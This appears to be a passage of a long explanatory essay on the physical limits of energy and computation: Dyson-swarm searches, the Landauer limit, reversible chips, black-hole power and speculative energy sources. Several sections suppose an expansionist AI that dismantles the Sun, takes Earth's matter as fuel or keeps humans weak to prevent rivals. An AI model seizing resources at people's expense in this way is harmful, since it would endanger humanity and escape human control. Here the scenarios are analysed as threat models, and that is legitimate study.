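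The most likely explanation is that distant galaxies happen to lie behind the stars. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at the shorter wavelength and 12 at the longer, so it can't separate a star from a galaxy one arcsecond away. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which can separate the two, and found in both cases that a dusty galaxy about an arcsecond from the star accounted for the excess. Other astronomers have detected radio emission near several of the remaining candidates. Some galaxies produce such emission, but M dwarfs rarely do.

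A galaxy has to line up with only about one star in 700,000 to produce seven candidates among five million stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that one rare type of dusty galaxy is common enough to explain all seven. Both candidates that Webb has examined turned out to be false alarms, but not all of the remaining candidates have been ruled out as Dyson swarms.

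If the rest are false alarms too, and the search would have caught every nearly complete sphere in its sample, the result would suggest that fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has one. The real limit is weaker, because the search also discarded stars whose infrared light seemed to have a natural source. The search would still provide little evidence about partial swarms. A swarm that took 1 per cent of its star's light would be hard to tell from dust, and one at 30 K would emit mostly around 100 micrometres, far beyond the wavelengths that WISE observed. The five million stars searched are also only about 0.002 per cent of those in the Milky Way.

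The absence of Dyson spheres would not show that advanced AIs use little energy, because there may be no advanced AIs nearby, or their swarms may be short-lived. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that only a limited number of belts of collectors can fit around a star without crossing, and that even a million years is brief on a cosmic timescale. If astronomers did find a swarm, they would struggle to tell whether its builders had left a gap for an inhabited planet.

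## Computers that need almost no energy

An AI could avoid competing with humans for energy by needing very little. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence does not seem to require gigawatts. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, but as far as anyone knows, computing itself does not. Vaire, a start-up founded in London, is designing hardware that it hopes will let computing grow without using more energy.

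### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit is a physical object with two possible states, such as a particle in the left or right half of a box. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. *Entropy* measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit takes W from 2 to 1 and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means releasing at least this much heat:

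E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains it by arguing that information cannot vanish. If the information does not move to another part of the computer, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

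### How far chips are from the limit

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) estimates how much more efficient chips could become. It measures efficiency in operations per joule, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases 8 bits, and the paper allows a little extra for intermediate steps, for a total of about 10 erasures per operation. That limits chips to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The paper puts the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³, so the limit is three million times higher.

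The gap is about the same for a 2026 chip. Nvidia's Rubin performs roughly 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second and draws around 2 kilowatts, which works out to about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule. The 2025 figure was somewhat high, since the widely used H100 performed only about 3 × 10¹² operations per joule. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a similar range. It estimates that the logic for one multiplication and one addition uses 0.1 to 5 trillionths of a joule, which is 4 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule, not counting the energy used to move data.

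Ordinary chips cannot get close to the ceiling, for two reasons. An 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them erase information. Each signal must also be strong enough that random heat does not flip it. The chance of a flip falls with the signal's energy E as e^(−E/kT), so keeping it to one in 10²⁵ takes about 58 kT, more than 80 times the Landauer limit. A chip that lost that much energy at each of 300 gates could do at most about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Davidson and colleagues cite a lower estimate from Epoch AI, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement in chips of the present kind.

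The table shows how much power computers at each level of efficiency would need to do the work of the world's data centres, which now draw an average of 55 GW. It assumes that these data centres all currently run at 10¹³ operations per joule.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 10¹³ | 55 GW |
| Best chips of the present kind | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 275 megawatts |
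| Landauer limit at 300 K | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18 kilowatts |
| Landauer limit at 30 K | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 kilowatts |

Eighteen kilowatts is about what an electric car uses on a motorway, so an AI that never did more computing than the world does now would use a negligible amount of energy.

Progress in that direction is slow. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70 per cent more efficient than the one it announced in 2021. At 70 per cent every five years, closing the gap would take 140 years. AI chips have improved faster than this, partly by using less precise arithmetic, but precision can only be reduced so far.

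Colder computers need less energy to erase each bit but radiate heat much more slowly. A computer at 30 K could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K, but only a thousandth as many per second for each square metre of radiator.

### Running a computation backwards

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle calculate without erasing any. The mathematician John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical step must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer showed that this holds only for steps that lose information. For example, adding 2 and 2 loses information because the answer 4 could also have come from 1 and 3. But if a computer changes each 0 to a 1 and each 1 to a 0, the original can be recovered from the result, so no information is lost.

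*Reversible computing* uses only steps that can be undone. One of its basic components, the Toffoli gate, takes in three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the logical AND of the first two, which is 1 only when both are 1. An ordinary AND gate outputs only that one bit and loses the inputs. A computer built entirely from Toffoli gates can do anything an ordinary computer can.

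Such a computer accumulates leftovers, because every step keeps its inputs. Landauer thought that they would fill the memory and make the machine useless, Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing anything:

1. The computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result.
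2. It copies the answer onto blank memory. Copying loses nothing.
3. It runs the calculation backwards, so that each step undoes itself and the workspace returns to its starting state.

A Toffoli gate turns the bits 1, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1. The computer copies the last bit, then applies the gate again to restore 1, 1, 0. Works in Progress compares the method to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every sign that they were there.

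Running a calculation forward and then backward doubles the time, and a long calculation fills a lot of memory before the computer reverses it. In 1989 Bennett showed that the computer can instead save its state at intervals and clear the steps in between. This needs much less memory, but the computer has to repeat some of the work.

Avoiding erasure is not enough to save energy, because electric circuits also lose heat whenever charge moves. If a charge Q flows through a wire of resistance R over a time t, the current is Q/t and the heat is:

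heat = (Q/t)² × R × t = Q²R/t

Moving the charge half as fast therefore halves the heat per operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so the chip draws a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, one of Vaire's founders, told FirstPrinciples that a user could then run twice as many chips and get the same speed for half the power bill.

On the earlier figures for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, doubling the number of chips would cost most of another $8 billion a year and save about $0.35 billion on electricity. Electricity would have to cost about 20 times as much for this to save money. Cheaper chips would help, but running them more slowly would still require more of them. To cut power a millionfold only by slowing chips down, the owner of a million chips would need a trillion, more than a hundred for every person alive. Real transistors also leak current while idle, so slowing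 them down beyond some point wastes energy.

### Prototypes

About a dozen research programmes have made reversible test chips since the 1980s, when advisers to the US government first recommended the idea, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). These chips draw about as much power as ordinary ones, but a special power supply recovers most of the energy at the end of each cycle and reuses it. The energy saved therefore depends heavily on how little the supply loses.

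Vaire's first chip, Ice River, has its recycling power supply on the chip itself. Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations, run before anyone had tested the chip, suggested it would recover half its energy. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) wrote that early tests of the components pointed to a similar saving, but that nobody had independently verified it. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported that in August 2025 the whole chip used about 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that an adder circuit on the chip improved by a factor of 1.41, which matches the 30 per cent saving, and a simpler array of capacitors by a factor of 1.77.

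A 30 per cent saving is about 0.15 orders of magnitude, while the gap to the Landauer limit is 6.5. The chip matters mainly because it recovered any net energy. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs a computing company and is not involved with Vaire, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had "a challenge ahead". Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to spread because it is slow and adding more chips costs money. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the early chips as proof of concept, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) says more demonstrations must follow. Vaire believes that all computing will be reversible within 15 years.

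Design software may help show where reversible computing would save energy. *RENESIS* (2026) converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and calculates whether the energy recovered exceeds the extra energy needed for added wiring, leftover outputs and running the circuit backward. It suggests that the method works best for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. AI does many calculations of this kind.

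Superconductors, which carry current without resistance at very low temperatures, have come much closer to the Landauer limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 adder that lost 24 kT at each junction, about 35 times the limit at its working temperature. In 2026 physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that a tiny whirlpool of current could store a bit at about five times the limit. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports that the estimate comes partly from simulations, and that one of the three reviewers opposed publication because the team had inferred the energy instead of measuring it.

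The whirlpool works at 4.2 K, and on Earth it needs a refrigerator to stay that cold. A perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K to room temperature, which is enough to cancel the whole advantage of a lower Landauer limit, and real refrigerators use several times more.

### Errors set a minimum

All computers make errors, and correcting them requires erasing information. When random heat flips a bit, the computer can detect and repair the error, but the record of it takes up memory. Clearing that record takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per error.

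If one operation in a trillion went wrong, correction alone would cost a trillionth of the Landauer limit per operation. But a slower computer leaves more time for errors during each operation. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that this sets a best speed. If friction costs a/t for an operation lasting a time t, and errors cost bt because they occur at a constant rate, the total is:

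cost = a/t + bt

Energy use is lowest when t = √(a/b), at 2√(ab). Better hardware can make a and b very small but not zero. A reversible AI would still need some energy and somewhere to put its heat, though perhaps very little of either per operation.

### Why efficiency may not reduce energy use

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper power had made engines worth using in more places. Economists call this a *rebound*. Halving the energy needed for a task lowers total energy use only if people do the task less than twice as often as before.

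Between 2010 and 2018, data centres' workload grew more than sixfold while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, according to a widely used estimate. Since then, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Their electricity use nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, from roughly 250 TWh a year to 485, although Nvidia's main AI chip became almost three times as efficient at 8-bit arithmetic over the same period.

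The change is sharper for AI. The energy needed for a given task is falling at least tenfold a year, and electricity use at AI data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, so the amount of AI work must have grown about fifteenfold. If it kept growing at that rate and software stopped improving, a sudden jump to the Landauer limit would cut energy use by a factor of three million, but growth would cancel that reduction in five and a half years.

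These figures show that large gains in efficiency can coincide with rising energy use, but they do not prove that efficiency caused the growth. AI also became more useful, and companies spent heavily in the hope of future profits. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that energy use is likely to keep rising as efficiency improves. The largest data centres already use only about 10 per cent extra energy for cooling and other overheads, so there is little left to save there, and AI models that generate their own training data do not run out of things to compute.

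Demand can stop growing, however. American homes use less electricity for lighting than they did before LED bulbs, because a room that is already bright enough does not need more light. An AI with a limited task might likewise use less energy as computers became more efficient, but not an AI that always had a use for another calculation.

### What an efficient AI runs short of

A reversible computer uses less energy by using more hardware, so matter becomes the scarcer resource. Lloyd calculates how much computing a given amount of matter could do. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most this many operations a second:

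rate = 2E/πħ

The largest possible E for a kilogram of matter is its whole mass-energy, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The computer must contain this energy but does not have to use it up. A computer running at this rate would be a plasma at around a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. For matter in its ordinary state, he gives a figure of 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which assumes that each of the kilogram's roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei stores a bit and changes it 10¹⁵ times a second.

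Even that would require almost perfect reversibility. A square metre of radiator at 300 K sheds 460 watts, the heat from 1.6 × 10²³ erasures a second. A one-kilogram computer with one such radiator could therefore make an erasure or an error at most once in every 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

This is also the strongest argument that an AI could leave humans alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could perform that many operations ten million billion times a second. An AI with almost any limited goal could fit its computers into a small asteroid, or even a suitcase, and not need the rest of the solar system.

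The same bound means that an AI that always wanted more computing would value every kilogram of matter, whether or not it could serve as fuel. The Sun contains over 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, so such an AI would have a reason to take the Sun apart for building material as well as collect its light. Competition between several AIs would strengthen this reason, since the one with the most machines would have an advantage. An AI with no rivals could be more patient, though it might see little harm in starting early if it could later turn one kind of machine into another.

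Dismantling the Sun would be extremely hard because overcoming its gravity takes as much energy as it emits in tens of millions of years. Finishing within 10,000 years would require thousands of times the Sun's present power output. An AI that could turn matter wholly into energy might manage this, but its machinery would also have to shed an enormous amount of heat.

The Sun holds more than 4,000 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium, but lifting a kilogram from its surface takes about 3,000 times as much energy as lifting one from Earth. An AI that needed solid material would probably use the asteroids, the Moon and Mercury first, and Earth long before the Sun.

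### Waiting for a colder universe

Since the Landauer limit falls with temperature, an AI might do best to wait for the universe to cool. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that advanced civilisations gather resources and then *aestivate*, sleeping through the warm period as some animals sleep through summer. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K, but it cools as the universe expands and will reach a final temperature of around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Even Earth's mass-energy could then erase more bits than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

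The practical gain would be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, bits flip mainly through quantum effects that cooling does not prevent, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might start computing when the temperature falls to that level, after roughly 270 billion years. It could still perform about 300 million times as many erasures as it could by computing today.

If this theory were right, an AI that planned to use Earth in 270 billion years could let people live on it until the Sun died and lose almost nothing. It would not need to put out the Sun to save fuel, because a typical star loses less than a thousandth of its mass by shining. But the sleepers in this theory first spread across large volumes of space and keep control of them. They would also need to stop younger civilisations from becoming rivals, so they might leave humans in peace only as long as humans stayed weak.

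Bennett and colleagues reject the physical argument for waiting. They agree that erasing a bit has to increase entropy somewhere, but deny that the entropy has to go into the background radiation. It can go into any object that is not already as disordered as possible. For example, an AI with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use that engine to clear its memory, pushing the entropy into the colder rock. This uses up *negentropy*, the difference between an object's entropy and the most it could have. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

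An AI that computed this way today would therefore gain nothing by waiting. On this account, a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it.

This objection to the 10³⁰ gain seems sound, since Sandberg and colleagues assume that stored energy can do unlimited work while the store itself can absorb no entropy. But the objection rests on a simple model, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the small amount of radiation in any finite volume might overturn both sides' conclusions. Both arguments also concern civilisations that want as much computation as possible.

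The correction makes things worse for the neighbours of an AI of that kind, because it removes the AI's reason to be patient and gives it a reason to take matter that has no value as fuel. With a little inert material, the AI could build an insulated container, trap some of the cold background radiation inside, and use it as a place to put entropy that it could later recover. It could repeat this for as long as it could find more matter, so even a dead rock at the same temperature as its surroundings would be worth taking to build the container walls.

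## Turning matter wholly into energy with black holes

By E = mc², seven tonnes of any material, whether uranium or sand, contain as much energy as humanity uses in a year. Ordinary fuels release only a tiny part of their mass-energy. A black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can get out, could in principle release nearly all of it. An AI that could harness a black hole this way could use gravel as fuel. As far as anyone knows, this needs no new laws of physics, but it does need engineering far beyond what people can do today.

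### How much energy different fuels release

The figures in the table are for heat, before any losses in generating electricity. *Black Holes at Work* (2009) gives the shares for chemical fuel, fusion and matter falling into a black hole, except for the theoretical limit of 42 per cent, which comes from *Fundamental Concepts* (2018).

| Process | Share of mass-energy released | Fuel for a year of world energy use |
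|---|---|---|
| Burning chemical fuel | about 0.00000001% | 70 billion tonnes, including oxygen |
| Splitting uranium | 0.09% | 7,800 tonnes |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 1,000 tonnes |
| Falling into a black hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 120 tonnes |
| Falling into one with the fastest plausible spin | 32% | 22 tonnes |
| Theoretical limit for falling matter | 42% | 17 tonnes |
| Hawking radiation | nearly 100% | 7 tonnes |

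Matter rarely falls straight into a black hole. It goes into orbit, collides with other matter, and forms a disc that glows as it spirals inwards. The energy has to escape before the matter crosses the edge of the hole, so the yield depends on how closely matter can orbit before it plunges in. Matter can orbit much closer to a fast-spinning hole. *Astrophysical Black Holes* (2019) puts the practical yield for such holes at 20 to 30 per cent.

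A black hole's spin also stores energy. Pinochet (2025) explains in *Rotating black holes* a method of extracting it that Roger Penrose proposed in 1969. An object enters the region just outside a spinning hole and splits in two. One piece falls in and slows the hole's spin, while the other flies out with more energy than the whole object had. Repeating this could extract at most 29 per cent of the hole's mass-energy.

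*A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) estimates that the disc around a black hole as heavy as a star could shine hundreds of times as brightly as an ordinary star. But the nearest known black hole is about 1,560 light years away. The heat from an AI there would not affect people on Earth, but the AI would need another source of energy for the first few thousand years.

### A black hole of a million tonnes

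Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes slowly evaporate by giving off radiation. In its simplest form, the power of a hole of mass M is:

P = ħc⁶/(15360πG²M²)

Here c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. Lighter black holes are hotter and emit more power. A black hole five times as heavy as the Sun emits about 10⁻³⁰ watts, too little to be useful, but one of 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) emits about 360 TW. It turns 4 grams of its mass into energy every second and would last about 2,700 years without new matter.

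These figures are badly wrong for so small a hole because the formula includes only light and treats the hole as an ordinary glowing ball. At about 120 trillion K, a million-tonne hole also emits electrons, neutrinos, quarks and other particles. *Are Black Hole Starships Possible* (Crane and Westmoreland, 2009) includes these particles and gives a power of 56,000 TW, a mass loss of 626 grams a second, and a lifetime of 16 to 17 years. The lifetime formula in *How Primordial Black Holes Change BBN* (2025) also gives about 16 years.

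The next table shows how quickly a black hole's power changes with its mass. The last row applies Crane and Westmoreland's formula to a black hole that would match humanity's present energy use.

| Mass | Power | Mass lost per second | Lifetime without feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million tonnes | 367,000 TW | 4.1 kg | 1 year |
| 1 million tonnes | 56,000 TW | 0.63 kg | 16–17 years |
| 1.8 million tonnes | 17,000 TW | 0.19 kg | about 100 years |
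| 6.7 million tonnes | 1,100 TW | 12 g | about 5,000 years |
| 41 million tonnes | 20 TW | 0.2 g | over a million years |

Nobody can switch off such a black hole. The only way to reduce its power is to add mass, and if nobody adds enough, it shrinks, gets hotter and finally explodes. According to the figures in *Primordial Black Holes* (2015), the last 10,000 tonnes disappear in about 500 seconds.

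Nobody has observed Hawking radiation. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would have a temperature of less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, so the background radiation of space would drown out its emission. Most physicists expect the effect to be real because it follows from well-tested theories, but *Warm Hawking Relics From Primordial Black Hole Domination* (2024) points out that a complete account needs a theory of quantum gravity, which does not yet exist. Small black holes left over from the Big Bang might provide a test, but astronomers have not found any, and one of a million tonnes would have evaporated long ago.

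### The difficulty of feeding it

A black hole that does not spin has a radius of 2GM/c². For a mass of a million tonnes, this is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than 1/500 the radius of a proton. Keeping the hole's mass constant would require getting 626 grams of matter per second into something that small.

Even if the owner fired a beam at nearly the speed of light, and everything close enough for gravity to capture fell in, the beam would have to be about 200 million times as dense as an atomic nucleus. Slower matter is easier for gravity to catch, but the hole's radiation would tend to blow it away. *Quantum-Mechanical Suppression of Accretion by Primordial Black Holes* (Loeb, 2024) found similar difficulties for much heavier holes, between the sizes of a proton and an atom. Such a hole takes in particles one at a time, because each particle is spread over a larger volume than the hole, and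 the outgoing radiation might stop the hole from feeding at all.

Crane and Westmoreland say they do not know whether holes this small can absorb matter. They suggest feeding a hole with particle beams or a surrounding disc of matter, or clustering several holes to make a larger target. Five years later, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) noted that nobody had yet worked out the thermodynamics of feeding a microscopic black hole.

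A black hole made from collected energy gives back no more than went into it, unless the AI can feed it ordinary matter. Without that added matter, the hole only stores energy, and the AI still needs the Sun or a similar source to make the next one.

The same difficulty would keep a small black hole that escaped on Earth from swallowing the planet. *Blocking the Hawking Radiation* (2014) explains that a hole's intake grows with the square of its mass while its losses shrink by the same factor, so below a certain mass it evaporates even inside very dense matter.

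### How one might be made

A million-tonne black hole contains 9 × 10²⁵ joules. Humanity would take about 140,000 years to use that much energy at its present rate, but the Sun emits it in a quarter of a second. Crane and Westmoreland calculate that a perfect solar panel 370 kilometres on a side, a million kilometres from the Sun, would collect enough energy in a year to make a black hole of about 1.5 million tonnes. Sunlight there is 22,000 times as strong as at Earth, and a panel that turned even a tenth of it into heat would reach about 2,300 K. More realistic collectors at Mercury's distance would need nearly twice the area of the Earth's surface, which is still a tiny fraction of a complete Dyson swarm.

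Squeezing the energy together is much harder. According to the *hoop conjecture*, which *The Physics of Black Holes and Their Environments* (2025) describes, a black hole forms when an object fits inside a hoop with the radius of a black hole of the same mass, whichever way the hoop is turned. Light seems suitable because any number of photons can share the same space. Crane proposed a spherical gamma-ray laser in *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity*, and he and Westmoreland later estimated its mass at about 10 billion tonnes, as much as an asteroid two kilometres across. They say that people have already built structures as large. This is hard to accept, since the concrete in the Three Gorges Dam weighs less than a hundredth as much.

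The laser would also need photons with very short wavelengths. If the wavelength has to match the radius of the hole, each photon needs about 830 billion electronvolts of energy. Crane and Westmoreland hope that 10 billion might be enough, but the atomic nuclei that would power their laser typically emit gamma rays of only a few million electronvolts.

They also leave out the particles that very intense light creates. Above about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ volts per metre, an electric field produces large numbers of electrons and positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, out of empty space. Making the million-tonne hole would take a field some 10²⁷ times stronger. Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues calculated in *No black holes from light* (2024) that these particles would fly out at nearly the speed of light and carry the energy away before a hole could form. They found that this rules out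 holes with radii from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁸ metres, or masses from a few grams to tens of thousands of Suns.

In their model, overcoming the losses for a million-tonne hole would take about 10⁶⁶ watts, while the brightest quasars emit 10⁴¹. The model stops being reliable at around 10⁵¹ watts, because the light would then arrive before the particles had time to leave. But *Can black holes be formed by focusing radiation?* (Blas, Cardoso and Ezquiaga, 2024) shows that two colliding beams would need about 10⁵² watts even without such losses. A pulse that powerful would have to deliver the energy equivalent of a million tonnes of matter within about 10⁻²⁶ seconds. The two-beam limit does not apply to a spherical laser, which would use a very large number of beams.

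Loeb (2024) objected in *Comment on "No Black Holes from Light"* that light could have formed black holes in the early universe, and could still form giant ones if it filled a large enough volume. Álvarez-Domínguez and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Comment on "No Black Holes from Light"* that both cases lie outside the conditions they had studied. Page (2025) raised a more serious objection in *Light Black Holes from Light*. Light travelling in a single direction produces no particles, so he imagines two flat, extremely thin pulses approaching each other head-on. If they are thin enough, a black hole forms around both before they overlap, trapping any particles they then produce. In one of his examples, each pulse's thickness is 1/24 of the hole's radius. For a million-tonne hole, that would take photons of roughly 3 trillion electronvolts.

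Page agrees that this will probably never happen. *Quantization of charged fields in the presence of intense electromagnetic fields* (2025), which returns to the 2024 model, now calls black holes from light "highly implausible" in the present-day universe rather than impossible. The result also covers only light. *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (2023) predicts that builders of microscopic black holes would collide high-energy particles, but they would still have to concentrate the energy equivalent of a million tonnes of mass in the same tiny space. An AI might find a way, but that possibility is a poor reason to expect it to leave sunlight for humans.

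### Whether humans would lose anything

If black holes could be fed, their fuel use would hardly affect anyone. A million-tonne black hole would consume about 20,000 tonnes of matter a year, so an asteroid one kilometre across would sustain it for more than 60,000 years.

On Earth, the hole's 56,000 TW would be nearly twice the amount of heat that might start the oceans boiling away. The simple photon formula underestimates this output, giving a warming of only about a fifth of a degree. Some of the energy would escape as neutrinos, which pass straight through the planet, but even if half of it did, the rest would be close to the danger level. A hole of 41 million tonnes would add only 20 TW, but it would be smaller than a proton and fall through any floor.

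If the million-tonne hole were as far away as the Moon, the Earth would intercept only about 4 TW of its heat, too little to matter. Its explosion would be more dangerous, because the last 10,000 tonnes could deliver up to 490 kilojoules of radiation per square metre to the Earth. In models of gamma-ray bursts, about 100 kilojoules per square metre severely damages the ozone layer. Crane and Westmoreland consider an explosion as far away as the Sun harmless, and the same calculation gives only about 3 joules per square metre at that distance.

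Even a hole kept at a safe distance would take a lot of material to build. The laser would weigh ten billion tonnes, more than five years of the world's steel output, so the builders would have to use material from asteroids. They would need the same kind of self-copying factory from Earth as a Dyson swarm would. They would also need to build the solar collectors first. Collectors that could provide enough energy to make a million-tonne hole every year would supply about 50 times as much power as one such hole. An AI near the Sun would therefore have little use for a hole it could not feed, except to carry energy to places without sunlight.

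An AI that could feed its black holes might keep adding more. If it started with one black hole in the asteroid belt and its energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, the waste heat would warm the Earth by a degree after about 210 years. The asteroids would run out roughly a century later. By then, unlike a solar-powered AI, it would have a reason to want the Earth as fuel, since the planet's mass-energy equals about 45 million years of the Sun's output.

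## Energy from physics not yet known

Sunlight, fusion and black holes all release energy under laws that physicists already know. A superintelligence might discover new laws, and with them a source of energy that humans have never used. Centauri Dreams' *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival* (2024) suggests that advanced civilisations might collect energy in ways "on the edge of our own fancy", and that astronomers may already have recorded the results without recognising them as artificial.

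Nobody can calculate the output of a machine based on an unknown law. But most specific proposals start from something physicists have measured, such as the density of dark matter, and those measurements limit how much energy any machine could extract. Some proposals require only a new particle, while others require an exception to a law that has passed every test so far.

| Proposal | What it would need | Energy available |
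|---|---|---|
| Engine driven by the Casimir force | An exception to conservation of energy | 0.0004 joules per square metre of plate, once |
| Dark energy | A state of space that contains less energy | 6 × 10¹¹ joules in the Earth's whole volume |
| Dark matter | A way to stop it and turn it into energy | 2,000 TW from all that crosses the Earth |
| Cosmic expansion | Cables millions of times stronger than any known | At most the mass-energy of the tethered objects |
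| Magnetic monopoles | A new particle that destroys ordinary matter | Nearly all the fuel's mass-energy |
| Engine that reuses its own waste heat | An exception to the second law | The same energy, over and over |
| A new universe | A theory of quantum gravity | None that anyone knows how to bring back |

### Energy from empty space

In quantum theory, no field can be perfectly still. The electromagnetic field can vibrate at many wavelengths, and each vibration keeps a minimum energy, called *zero-point energy*, even at absolute zero. Adding this up over all wavelengths down to the shortest that current theories can handle gives more than 10¹¹⁰ joules per cubic metre. Advocates of tapping this energy, such as the American physicist Harold Puthoff, point out that experiments have confirmed that empty space is full of activity.

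The best-known sign of it is the *Casimir force*, which pulls together two uncharged metal plates in a vacuum. Fewer wavelengths fit between the plates than outside them, so the space between them holds less energy, and it holds less still as they move closer. For perfect plates a distance a apart, the pressure is:

P = π²ħc/(240a⁴)

When the plates are one micrometre apart, the pressure is about a hundred-millionth of atmospheric pressure. At 10 nanometres it slightly exceeds atmospheric pressure. Experimenters have measured the force, and a device could in principle collect energy as the plates close, but only about 0.0004 joules per square metre for a final gap of 10 nanometres. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 2.3 million square kilometres of fresh plates every second, an area larger than Greenland.

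To run continuously, the engine has to pull the plates apart and start again. *Thermodynamic properties of the quantum vacuum* shows that this takes exactly as much energy as the plates released when they came together, just as lifting a weight back up takes as much energy as it released in falling.

Inventors have looked for ways to separate the plates again using less energy. One idea is to slide a plate sideways until it no longer faces the other, lift it while nothing is pulling on it, and slide it back. *Gedanken experiments with Casimir forces, vacuum energy, and gravity* (2011) argues that a sideways force almost certainly resists the sliding, and that overcoming it uses up all the energy gained. Another idea is to make the plates less reflective before separating them, which weakens the attraction. *Extraction of Zero-Point Energy from the Vacuum* (2009) explains that this change,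 made for example by draining the plates' electric charge, takes at least as much energy as the engine gains. One published analysis seemed to show a net gain, but a step-by-step check found none. *The Role of Quantum Vacuum Forces in Microelectromechanical Systems* accepts that the energy could do work once, but notes that nobody has conceived of a closed cycle that extracts it.

Space appears to contain some energy of its own. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and astronomers attribute this to *dark energy*, which has a density of about 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre. This is more than 10¹²⁰ times smaller than the zero-point estimate, and nobody knows why. The Earth's volume of 1.08 × 10²¹ cubic metres contains about 6 × 10¹¹ joules of dark energy, roughly the energy in a hundred barrels of oil. Humanity uses that much in 0.03 seconds. Meeting humanity's energy needs for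 a year would require extracting all the dark energy from a volume about 850 times the Sun's.

Even if the larger estimate were right, an AI could not use zero-point energy to do work. Fields release energy only by moving to a lower state, and zero-point energy is what the known fields still have in their lowest state. Space might have a lower state that it has not yet reached. In the standard theory, an AI that released energy by moving space to that state would destroy itself and everyone else, because a bubble of the new state would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy every atom in its path.

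### Energy from dark matter

Astronomers infer from the motions of stars and galaxies that the universe contains about five times as much *dark matter* as ordinary matter. Nobody knows what it consists of. Near the Sun its density is about 0.4 gigaelectronvolts per cubic centimetre, equivalent to roughly one hydrogen atom in every 2.5 cubic centimetres. The Sun carries the Earth through it at around 250 kilometres a second. Multiplying density, speed and the area of the Earth's disc gives the power that would be available if something converted all of it:

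6.4 × 10⁻⁵ J/m³ × 2.5 × 10⁵ m/s × 1.27 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 2,000 TW

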